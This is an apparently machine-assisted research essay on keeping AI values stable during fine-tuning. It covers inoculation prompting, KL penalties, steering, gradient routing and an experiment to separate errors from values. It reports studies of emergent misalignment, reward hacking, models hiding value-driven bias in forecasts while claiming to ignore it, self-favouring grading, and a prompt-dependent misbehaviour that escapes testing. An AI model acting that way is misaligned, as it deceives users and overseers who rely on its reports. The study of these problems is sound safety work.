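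Cheung and Yang thus kept the intended effect of the data and removed a side effect. But warmth is itself a behavioral tendency, so they separated one value from another rather than a skill from a value. The models' scores on MMLU, a broad exam, also fell modestly.

### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also leave the training examples unchanged and add an instruction that explains the bad behaviour in them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put a system prompt such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each example in a bad dataset, fine-tuned a model on these prompted examples, and removed the prompt for testing. Bad answers are unsurprising after such a prompt, so training changes the model's general behaviour less than it would without the prompt.

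The simplest demonstration fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on correct answers to mathematics questions, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals on other subjects too. When every training example included the prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after training, often still in capitals.

Inoculation prompting also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained with the "malicious, evil" prompt still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed, but they almost never gave misaligned answers to general questions. The same prompt also reduced the misalignment caused by training on a dataset of odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. A placebo prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws had no such effect. These results fit Betley's educational control, where the user's stated reason for wanting insecure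 code seems to act as an inoculation prompt.

Wichers and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), sketch a simple model of why this works. Suppose the training data show a trait at level D, and the untrained model shows it at level S when the instruction is present. Training changes the trait by D − S in the presence of the instruction, and a fraction k of that change carries over to ordinary use:

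change without the instruction = k × (D − S)

Let k be 1, and suppose the data show the trait at 90 on a scale of 100. A model that starts at 0 and trains without an instruction will rise by 90. If an instruction already raises the trait to 80, training adds only 10. The best instruction therefore brings out the bad trait as strongly as the data do, without affecting the desired skill. If it also brought out the skill, the model would learn less of that too.

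Finding such an instruction is harder when every example contains both the trait and the skill. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on evil answers written in capitals. The capitals stood in for something harmless that the model should learn. With no defence, the model scored 92 out of 100 for evil and wrote 99% of its text in capitals. When each example carried one of three inoculation prompts, the evil score fell to 32, but the share of text in capitals also fell, to 55%. Using one fixed prompt throughout nearly eliminated the evil but also blocked the capitals.

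That is a serious drawback, and the training set-up may explain some of it. Grant and colleagues trained the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which they found makes inoculation suppress neighbouring habits more strongly. Tan and colleagues also saw GPT-4.1 learn less capitalization when they inoculated it against Spanish, but didn't see this in Qwen.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) suggests a refinement for datasets where only some examples contain the bad trait. Those examples get a fixed inoculation prompt, while clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and prompts that tell the model to reject the bad instruction. This is meant to tie the bad trait to a narrow trigger while letting the wanted traits generalize.

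An inoculated model may still have the trait. Tan and colleagues could bring out broad misalignment with a system prompt that was about writing code and didn't ask for misconduct. This is especially worrying for a code reviewer, since its system prompt will probably say something similar. Testing can also miss the problem. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, most of the remaining evil behavior disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training, so a model could pass a test under one prompt and misbehave under another.

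Tan's experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, but Anthropic's study of reward hacking had a similar result in reinforcement learning. Telling the model that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced its other misconduct.

### Penalties, steering and mixed-in data

A developer can also add a penalty for departing from the earlier model's behaviour. Training then minimizes

total loss = task loss + λ × KL(new model ‖ earlier model)

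The task loss measures how badly the model fits the new examples, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If the new model gives option i probability pᵢ and the earlier model gave it qᵢ, the divergence is

KL = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the models agree exactly. Suppose the earlier model reported a security hole with probability 0.9 and hid it with probability 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.51 if the new model hides the hole half the time, but only 0.04 if it hides it 20% of the time. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more than small ones, and the new model could become twice as likely to hide a hole with only a small penalty.

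Ideally, the developer would calculate the penalty on prompts unrelated to the new task, such as dilemmas about honesty, so that the model stays free to change its answers about chemistry. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* calculates it on the training examples, which is simpler but discourages the new answers the model is supposed to learn.

Preventative steering protects a model by adding an unwanted trait during training. The developer takes a persona vector v for the trait, adds it to the activations h at one layer, and removes it when training ends:

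h′ = h + εv

With a large enough ε, the model is already more evil than it needs to be to fit the training data, so training pushes it the other way. Grant and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-7B. Training on evil data normally moves the activations along the evil direction, but with ε above about 0.75, it moved them in the opposite direction. The undefended model again scored 92 for evil. Training with ε = 2 reduced the score to 33, and ε = 9 reduced it to 3. In the test with capitals, ε = 2 cut capitals to 51%, so steering suppressed the harmless habit about as much as inoculation did.

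Steering was much better than inoculation at reducing a trait the model already had. Grant and colleagues took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on evil data. The model trained with steering ended 61 points less evil than the one trained without it, while inoculation with three prompts made a difference of less than one point. But steering was less reliable across traits and models. It reduced the score for making things up only from 99 to 86. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on evil data, the steered model scored 56 for evil and the inoculated model 0.9, although the two methods had performed about equally on Qwen. Applying the same defence to every model on a panel could therefore leave them with different values.

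Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes a direction instead of adding one. If v has length 1, deleting it from the activations gives

h′ = h − (h · v)v

so the model can't use that direction to fit the training data. The cost could be high, since blocking persona directions throughout fine-tuning in Nadaf's experiment kept the model from learning even the narrow behaviour in its training data. A direction that carries both suspicion of people and suspicion of code would be a bad one to delete from a code reviewer.

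Deleting the direction only from the gradient, the signal used to adjust the network during training, doesn't work. When Grant and colleagues tried this on evil data, the model's evil score stayed at 90. Forcing the gradient to point away from evil lowered the score to 0.5, but training for more than one pass through the data this way made the model incoherent.

A developer can also mix good examples into the training data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* describes a way to choose them from a general instruction dataset. The researchers scored each answer by how much less likely deliberately misaligned models were to give it than an aligned model was. They excluded refusals and added enough of the highest-scoring answers to increase the training data by 5%.

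The comparison of these defences used Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. The first two columns of results below are averages over those four datasets. The algebra task swaps the meanings of the symbols, so a plus sign might mean "subtract". The mathematics results come from reinforcement learning on a smaller Qwen model, which scored 66.3% before training.

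| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Bad answers in the trained subject | Algebra with swapped symbols | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.0% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 91.0% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 34.9% | 38.3% |
| Mixed-in good examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 36.1% | 91.3% (randomly chosen examples) |

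A high rate of bad answers in the trained subject is a good sign here, because it means the defence didn't stop the model from learning what was in the data. By that standard, mixing in good examples did best. Inoculation was weak on this model but worked better on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Most of these figures come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

The KL penalty's failure on the algebra task is a serious drawback for anyone who wants a model to make different errors. The task requires answers that the earlier model would almost never have given, and the penalty for those is large. On questions in Faroese, the penalized model scored 44.6%, slightly better than the 41.6% without a penalty. Perhaps the earlier model had no strong tendencies in Faroese for the training to overcome. If that is right, the penalty lets a model learn new things but keeps it from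 unlearning its old mistakes, which it probably shares with other models. The protection is also fragile, since Soligo and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that misalignment spreads again after a little training without the penalty.

Steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. The evil vector may have made those answers too poor to learn from. A weaker vector did no harm, but the model's score didn't improve either.

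*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the success of mixed-in examples. In its experiments, a few aligned examples seemed to cure emergent misalignment almost immediately, but the effect was largely due to the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. Good examples that happen to be shorter or longer than the bad ones could improve a model's score for reasons mostly unrelated to its values.

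### Confining what a model learns to chosen weights

Gradient routing lets a model learn unwanted material but puts it in weights that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a few neurons and attention heads in each layer and trained the network as follows:

- Examples labelled as unwanted update only the reserved weights.
- Examples labelled as wanted run with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to do without them.
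- Unlabelled examples update all the weights.

The researchers reserved some of a model's weights for the knowledge they wanted to remove, then set those weights to zero after training. They tested this on knowledge, not values, by training a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removing what it had learned about biology. At any given level of general knowledge, the model kept less biology than models trained on text without the biology articles. Reaching the same general performance took about 6% more computing.

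The method also works with imperfect labels. In a test with small bilingual models, unlabelled examples of the unwanted language still mostly updated the reserved weights, presumably because those weights already handled that language. This would be useful for values, since nobody can label every example that might affect them. Deleting the reserved weights also made biology hard to relearn. Relearning it took 92 million tokens of further training, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method, though strict filtering did equally well.

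*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) comes closer to values by applying the idea to reward hacking. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new neurons to the network, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags attempts at a task that look like cheating. Flagged attempts update only the set to be deleted, at double strength, while other attempts update both sets. Deleting that set reduced or stopped the cheating, and the model kept its improved performance on the tasks. When the researchers instead used the same monitor to discard or penalize flagged attempts, the model still learned to cheat.

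This is close to what a panel's developer wants, because the training improved a skill and the deletion removed a bad tendency that came with it. But GRAFT relies on some attempts being honest. In Betley's data, every example of insecure code contains both coding skill and betrayal of the user, so deleting the weights that learned from them would remove both. The business training that Anthropic left out of Opus 4.8 could have the same problem if the model learned to bargain and to lie in the same negotiations.

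*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the approach to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many smaller networks, called experts. Hazardous text updates only a designated group of experts, and general text updates only the others. The routers, which choose the experts for each token, are trained on both kinds of text, while the attention layers and other shared weights stay frozen. General text never passes through the designated experts, so the model learns to work without them.

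A developer might instead train each model's special skill into new weights and freeze a core shared by the whole panel to preserve its values, but freezing the core wouldn't be enough. The Qwen models in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* became misaligned through LoRA, which leaves all the original weights unchanged. A model's behaviour depends on the old and new weights together, so adding a few weights can change it. The models would also share any errors that come from the core.

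### The same value training for different base models

In a two-stage plan, developers would first use different text or architectures to build base models that make different errors, then train all of the models on the same examples of good conduct. This would allow large differences in pretraining, provided that the later training gives the models similar values.

Other studies suggest that the same data push different base models in the same direction. Most of the datasets Ye's group assembled had the same side effect in all five other models they tried, and the four base models in *Value Drifts* took on the positions common in their fine-tuning data. But models that move in the same direction can still end up far apart.

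Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models from different developers on identical sets of 1,431 conversations and counted how many of 300 harmful requests each model answered.

| Training data | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 60% | 37% | 94% | 58 points |
| EmpatheticDialogues (empathetic chats) | 75% | 88% | 59% | 90% | 31 points |
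| ESConv (emotional support) | 55% | 44% | 41% | 85% | 44 points |
| Empathetic chats processed by another method | 78% | 84% | 79% | 89% | 11 points |
| PersonaFuse (blunt, sceptical users) | 36% | 43% | 34% | 51% | 17 points |

The gap narrowed with every dataset. Llama's very high starting rate accounts for much of this, but without Llama the gap still narrowed with every dataset except EmpatheticDialogues. The processed empathetic chats made the models most alike, but all four then answered more than three-quarters of the harmful requests. PersonaFuse is more encouraging because it narrowed the gap while reducing every model's rate. Part of Llama's improvement may be due to selection, because Cheung and Yang chose this kind of data after testing ten kinds on Llama with the same requests.

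Training on the same data can also make models less alike. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three models that started within about 3 points of one another, and after training on the unfiltered Alpaca data the models were 38 points apart. Even Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1, responded very differently. Some of the difference may be noise, since training on 1,000 random Alpaca examples raised Llama 3's rate to 37%, but training on 10,000 raised it only to 24%.

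None of these datasets was designed to teach a full set of values. Similar rates also don't show that two models have similar values. If two models each answer 40% of harmful requests, one might help with fraud and refuse anything about weapons, while the other does the opposite.

The experiment by Tice's group is closer to the two-stage plan, because it gave identical later training to models with different pretraining. The models still differed widely afterwards in how often they chose the misaligned action. They shared an architecture and most of their training text, so base models that differ enough to make very different errors might be harder to train toward the same values. However, the later training consisted of general instructions and preferences, and training aimed directly at the misaligned behavior might have reduced the differences more.

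OpenAI's models diverged despite their common Model Spec, partly because its rules can conflict. Developers who want their models to have the same values would need to agree on how models should resolve such conflicts, and include examples of them in the shared training data.

The order of the two stages also matters. If a developer adds a skill after the value training, the new data can shift the values again, as harmful advice did to all of Tice's models. The common value training would then have to come last, and the developer would have to repeat it, or at least retest the models, after each update.

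### Adding one model's fine-tuning to another

Task arithmetic offers a shortcut. The developer fine-tunes one model and subtracts its old weights from its new ones. The result is a task vector, τ, which the developer adds to another model's weights:

new weights = other model's weights + λτ

A chat vector is a task vector for assistant training, computed by subtracting a base model's weights from those of its chat version. A company could train one copy of a base model on chemistry and another on law, then add the same chat vector to both instead of giving each its own assistant training.

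Adding the same vector τ to two models' weights doesn't guarantee the same change in behaviour. When τ is small, a model's outputs change by about Jτ, where J is the response matrix from the argument about subliminal learning. J differs between the chemistry and law models, so τ affects them differently. But if neither model has moved far from their common base, J should be similar in both, and so should the effect of τ.

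This argument fails for separately pretrained models. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves a network's behaviour unchanged but moves its weights to different positions. Neuron 900 in one network may therefore do the same job as neuron 5 in another. A task vector from the first network would then alter unrelated parts of the second and might do little more than add noise. If the architectures differ, the two networks may not even have the same number of weights.

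The method therefore suits models that share a base, and such models are likely to make many of the same errors. The method also transfers everything the fine-tuning changed, so a chat vector made from a model that learned to be polite and learned a few false beliefs will contain some of both.

### When shared values bring back shared errors

Giving models the same value training might also undo some of the differences in skill that a developer has created. This is an inference, because these studies did not compare the models' errors before and after such training. The closest evidence comes from Goel's group, which found that similarity rises more steeply with accuracy among instruction-tuned models than among base models, though the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

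Value data can make models err together by teaching them to refuse the same questions. Take the three models that are each wrong on 10% of questions, with independent errors, so that a majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time. Suppose common training in caution makes all three refuse the same 2% of questions, chosen without regard to difficulty, and that a refusal counts as an error. Each model's error rate rises only from 10% to 11.8%, but the vote's rises from 2.8% to 4.7%. Testing each model separately would show only the small loss of accuracy, not the reduced benefit of voting, which used to cut the error rate by a factor of 3.6 and now cuts it by a factor of 2.5.

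Training data about values can lower a model's skills even when the data don't teach refusal. In the experiment by Tice's group, documents about well-behaved AIs lowered a model's scores on easy science questions. If the same documents made every model on a panel fail the same questions, the models' errors would become more correlated. The harm to the panel would be smaller if each model failed different questions.

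A penalty that pulls every model towards one common reference model has a more predictable effect. As a simplification, give each model a score on a question that is positive when it answers correctly and negative when it doesn't. Suppose that skill training alone would give model i a score of aᵢ, that the reference scores r, and that both the task loss and the penalty grow with the square of the distance from these scores. The best compromise is

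(aᵢ + λr) / (1 + λ)

and the difference between any two models shrinks by a factor of 1 + λ. If two models would have scored 2 and −2, the reference scores −3, and λ is 1, they end up at −0.5 and −2.5. The model that would have been right is now wrong, along with the other one, because the reference was wrong.

Applying the penalty only to questions about conduct would reduce this effect, though some of it might still spread to ordinary tasks through features they share with those questions. A developer could also penalize each model for departing from its own earlier version instead of from a common reference. That would avoid making the models' errors more similar, but it would also preserve any differences in values that the models started with.

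## How separation could be tested

A test of separation has to measure errors and values in the same models, so it has to distinguish the two. That isn't always possible from a model's answers.

Suppose a model advises on a treatment with a benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 100. Recommending the treatment is right only if

10 > w × 100 × p

where p is the probability of harm and w is the weight that harm deserves. If p is really 0.15 and w should be 1, the right-hand side is 15, so the model should advise against the treatment. One model recommends it because it puts p at 0.05, which makes the right-hand side 5. Another model knows that p is 0.15 but gives harm a weight of only 0.5, which makes it 7.5. One has made an error and the other has different values, but their answers are identical.

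Changing the size of the benefit would help a little. At a benefit of 6, the mistaken model would still recommend the treatment and the other would not. But varying the benefit reveals only the product of w and p. A model with p = 0.075 and w = 1 would make the same recommendation as the model with p = 0.15 and w = 0.5 at every possible benefit.

Some standard results in decision theory derive a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *State-Dependent Utilities* that these probabilities are unique only given an assumption about which outcomes have the same value in every state. If an observer assumes that the harm always counts as 100, the choices imply p = 0.075, but if the observer assumes 50, the same choices imply p = 0.15.

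### Why more observation doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The resulting policy, π = p(R), gives the agent's action in every situation. Even an observer who knows the whole policy cannot rule out any reward function, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π.

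The natural response is to choose the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their main step shows why this doesn't work. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can generate the policy, and a few more lines of code can turn the policy into one of these explanations:

- The agent wants nothing and follows the policy anyway.
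- The agent wants only to do whatever the policy prescribes, and always succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid doing what the policy prescribes, and always fails.

Each explanation is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest one. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also adds almost no length. A doctor who wants patients to recover and chooses well will write the same prescriptions as one who wants them to suffer and chooses the worst possible way to achieve that.

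Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these degenerate ones, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They present this as a conjecture, and it is open to doubt because the degenerate explanations have to contain the whole policy, which is also complex. If the shortest way to specify a doctor's behaviour is to specify her aims and biases, the reasonable explanation could be the simplest. Similar reasoning would also cast doubt on physics, since someone could always write the whole history of the universe into its initial conditions and make the laws unnecessary. The sign reversal is harder to dismiss, because even if the reasonable explanation is shorter than its reverse, a difference of a few symbols is weak evidence about what somebody wants.

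People nevertheless judge one another's aims routinely, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone. Such assumptions may not have to be exact. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) finds that, under certain conditions, small errors in a model of how someone makes decisions cause only small errors in the inferred goals. This result helps only an observer who already has a roughly correct model of the decision-maker.

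An experimenter comparing AI models therefore has to write down such assumptions. One reasonable assumption is that a model uses the probability stated in its prompt. The experimenter can then ask about the treatment at many stated probabilities and find where the model stops recommending it. That happens at p = 10 / (100w), so the experimenter can calculate the weight w from the switching point.

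| | Model that misjudges the risk | Model that gives harm less weight |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the treatment as first described | Yes | Yes |
| Probability of harm, when asked | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Stated probability at which it stops recommending | 0.10 | 0.20 |

### When a stated belief contains a value

Asking for the probability helps only if the model also acts on the number it gives. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a way to check this. If a model's stated probability reflects all its information about the risk, then among patients for whom it states a 15% risk, the treatment should be equally dangerous for those it would treat and those it would refuse. If the real risk is 5% in one group and 25% in the other, the model's choices draw on information that its stated probability leaves out.

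*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities models state with the switching points their actions imply. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, even when the meaning was supposed to be the same. The strongest models mostly did not, and they came closer to acting on the probabilities they stated. Asking for probabilities should therefore work better with more capable models, though even their actions don't always match what they state.

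A model's values can also change the probability it states. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user who was thinking of investing in an AI company asked for the chance that the "AI bubble" would burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was their own maker, Anthropic, than when it was a competitor. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The Claude models' answers often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the forecast.

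A model might reasonably have thought the question was about the particular company. To rule this out, Betley and colleagues showed models a sceptical tweet that merely tagged one company, then asked for the chance that any company would reach human-level AI using language models. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic.

In another test, models estimated odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates would fall on each side half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the side that favored the good cause about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so about 58%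 of the time.

In one run, where the good cause needed an estimate below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 48, then 41, then 36, while writing in its reasoning that it was ignoring the bet. A Qwen model, by contrast, openly planned to help the good cause. The bias was about as strong as in any version even when the only consequence was whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

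Leakage would be a particular problem on a panel of models that review one another. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers that were all written by one model but labelled with the names of different models. Claude Code gave higher marks to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to mark fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. A researcher who saw only the marks might record this bias as errors of judgement.

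In the treatment example, a model that favours treatment might report a risk of 0.05 because a low number supports its recommendation. The experimenter would then record a factual error when the cause was a value. To avoid this, the experimenter can change which answer the model's values favour while keeping the facts the same. For instance, they could ask for the risk once when a low figure supports the treatment and once when a low figure counts against it. A model whose error was purely factual would report the same number both times.

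Finding no difference between the two answers is weaker evidence, because the model may have no preference about the decision. GPT models may have shown less bias because they have weaker preferences about donations and OpenAI, rather than because they keep their preferences out of their estimates. Betley and colleagues also developed most of the tests on Claude models, which could make Claude look worse than the others.

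### How small a change in values can a test detect?

Even a well-designed question about a model's values produces different answers when a researcher asks it twice. Kaplan (2026) tried to measure this noise in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or autonomy than its task needs, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each question had six wordings. Another 35 questions were harmful requests that the model should refuse. A separate language model classified each answer as aligned or not.

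Kaplan started with a null test, in which the same model answers every question twice and the difference should be zero. Across 40 models and settings, the two sets of answers on self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness rather than from the classifier, so asking more questions improves precision more than using a better classifier.

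Kaplan next created changes of known strength by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. With 30 questions, the method could reliably detect shifts in self-interest of about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and of about 6 to 11 points in the noisier cases. With only 35 harmful requests, it could miss a change of 11 to 23 points in refusals.

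An overall score can hide much larger changes in particular kinds of conduct. In a preliminary run that covered seven kinds, fine-tuning on harmful advice lowered Qwen's overall rate of aligned answers by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but lowered its score on self-interest by about 18 points. A result picked out for its size is likely to be inflated, so Kaplan wrote new questions for the main study, where the self-interest score fell by 12 points.

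Qwen3.5-9B can answer with or without writing out its reasoning first, and the results differed greatly between the two settings. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers about self-interest, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
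| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama, which has no reasoning mode | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

Testing with reasoning on would have revealed nothing wrong with a model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning off, the same model gave the aligned answer 30 percentage points less often. Even 256 tokens of reasoning masked about four-fifths of the shift at that proportion of harmful data. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model didn't seem to be planning something harmful and then giving an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly, or that reasoning allows its earlier safety training to take effect again. It isn't known whether reasoning masks shifts as thoroughly in larger models.

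For a developer who wants to add a skill, the models trained only on correct advice are more relevant. Kaplan detected no decline on self-interest in either model, though the test could have missed a fairly large one in Llama. But Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell 19 points after the training. Qwen's fell 31 points with reasoning off and 9 points with reasoning on, though the 9-point drop was within the noise. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons, so they need repeating, but they agree with what Qi's group found. Training on correct data about a useful subject may have left one value roughly unchanged while weakening another.

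Kaplan also measured particular traits from the models' activations, using a method similar to persona vectors. Qwen's power-seeking score rose steadily with the share of harmful data, even where its answers with reasoning on did not change. But training on correct advice alone moved the score about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without worsening the model's behaviour on self-interest. A developer who relied on the score alone would get a false alarm, so it needs to be compared with the score of a model trained on harmless data.

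### Telling misconduct from lost skill

A model that gives a bad answer after fine-tuning may have worse values, or it may only be less capable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called EMERGE to help distinguish the two. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then scored the resulting 104 models on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data, since a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it.

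For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no shift in behaviour, so the prompts alone didn't cause the shifts seen with the original answers. This seems more reassuring than Kaplan's result on refusals, but the two studies used different models, questions and training settings, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

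They measured each behaviour's change as a share of the room it had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives 50% of the time before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The researchers also tested the models on science questions, arithmetic problems and following instructions. They flagged a model as doubtful if its average score on these tests fell by more than 5 points while its misconduct rose.

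Ministral-3-14B, which was flagged, had by far the largest average shift, 0.565. It had also lost 6.7 points of capability, so part of its apparent misalignment may be lost skill. Gemma-3-4B lost nearly as much capability but had a much smaller shift, 0.217, so lost skill can't fully explain Ministral's shift.

A flag like this signals that skill and values may be confused, but doesn't separate them. For example, the benchmark scores hallucination, one of the eight behaviours, by comparing answers with the facts, so a model that has forgotten a fact could get the same score as one that has become careless about the truth. The capability tests also give only average scores, not error correlations.

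Domingues and colleagues compared their eight scores with the single rate most studies use, which is based on the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment work. The single rate was a fair guide to how much a model had changed overall, but less so to the ways it had changed. In 68% of model pairs with identical rates, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. Training on one set of bad mathematics answers produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions but a shift of 0.31 in deception. The members of a panel could therefore all have the same single rate and still have quite different values.

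One model, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed on any dataset. It mixes Mamba-style layers with ordinary attention, and the researchers suspect that their form of fine-tuning couldn't reach much of the network. This may be a first hint that architecture affects how easily training changes a model's values, but the model also differs from the others in many ways.

### A joint experiment

These methods fit together into an experiment that would measure competence diversity and value diversity on the same models. Suppose a developer wants models that review code for security holes and miss different ones. The experiment would start from one open model and train it with four recipes:

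- A, the reference, fine-tunes the model on worked reviews of ordinary business software.
- B uses the same number of reviews, but of software for other purposes.
- C uses reinforcement learning, with a reward for finding holes that the researchers planted.
- D first trains the model on a large body of mathematical text, then applies recipe A.

Each recipe runs five times with different seeds, which gives 20 models. The analysts treat five more runs of recipe A as a separate recipe, which provides a null test. Another five runs use recipe A with a known share of reviews that conceal a hole, to check that the experiment can detect a shift. The researchers also test the starting model, because otherwise they would miss any change that all the recipes cause, such as a general decline in refusals.

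To compare the models' errors fairly, the researchers need all the models to have about the same accuracy, say 80%. They would stop each training run when the model reaches 80% on a set of questions reserved for that purpose, and measure errors on a different set. Some recipes will take longer to reach 80%, and longer training may itself weaken a model's earlier values, so the researchers should also compare the recipes after equal amounts of training.

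To measure errors, every model reviews the same 2,000 pieces of code with known holes, and the researchers calculate the error correlation for each pair of models. To measure values, every model faces about 150 situations for each kind of conduct, such as reporting a hole to a client who would rather not know. Each situation is worded six ways. Kaplan estimated that detecting a 5-point shift in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions. The prompts state all the relevant facts and probabilities, so that a model can't give the wrong answer only because it misjudged them. Some situations come in pairs that reverse what the model has at stake, to detect leakage. The models answer with reasoning on and off, in conversation and as agents with tools.

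Two models from one recipe will differ a little because of their seeds and the randomness of their answers. The question is whether models from different recipes differ more than that. Let x be a model's score on one kind of conduct. If recipes A and B have true averages μ_A and μ_B, then on average

(squared distance between an A model and a B model) − (squared distance between two models of one recipe) = (μ_A − μ_B)²

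where the second term is the mean of the figures for A and B. Random variation adds the same amount to both terms and cancels, which leaves only the effect of the recipe.

Before they start, the researchers also need to set an equivalence margin, the largest difference they will count as no difference. They should claim that two recipes lead to equivalent values only if the whole 90% interval for the difference lies inside that margin. A statistical test that fails to find a shift isn't enough, because a small experiment will miss most shifts. A margin of 5 percentage points would allow a model from one recipe to leave up to one more hole in twenty unreported than a model from the other. A developer whose models guard something important would want a narrower margin. Kaplan calculated similar bounds but acknowledges choosing them after the measurements.

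A recipe should have to pass a separate test for each kind of conduct, which is a demanding standard. If a recipe that changes nothing has a 95% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 66% chance of passing all of them.

The experiment could also test whether people and AI models can predict value shifts. Before training starts, they would forecast which recipes will shift which values. Some recipes will presumably shift none, so the experiment would reveal false alarms, where a forecaster predicts a shift that doesn't happen. Ye's collection could not reveal these because all its datasets have known side effects.

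### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how often each model reports the hole to the reluctant client and how the recipes' errors compare.

| Recipe | Holes reported in the five runs (%) | Mean | Points below A (90% interval) | Error correlation with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90, 91, 92, 93, 94 | 92 | | 0.60 (between A's own runs) |
| B | 89, 90, 91, 92, 93 | 91 | 1 (−0.9 to 2.9) | 0.35 |
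| C | 83, 84, 85, 86, 87 | 85 | 7 (5.1 to 8.9) | 0.40 |
| D | 82, 86, 90, 94, 98 | 90 | 2 (−4.0 to 8.0) | 0.30 |

Recipe B does what the developer wants. Two models from recipe A both fail on 13.6% of the code (0.2² + 0.6 × 0.16), while a model from A and one from B both fail on only 9.6%. The average squared distance between A and B models on the values score is 5, the same as between two runs of one recipe, and the interval for the difference lies well inside the 5-point margin. If the other kinds of conduct gave similar results, this would be evidence that errors and values can be separated in practice, at least for this starting model and this change of data.

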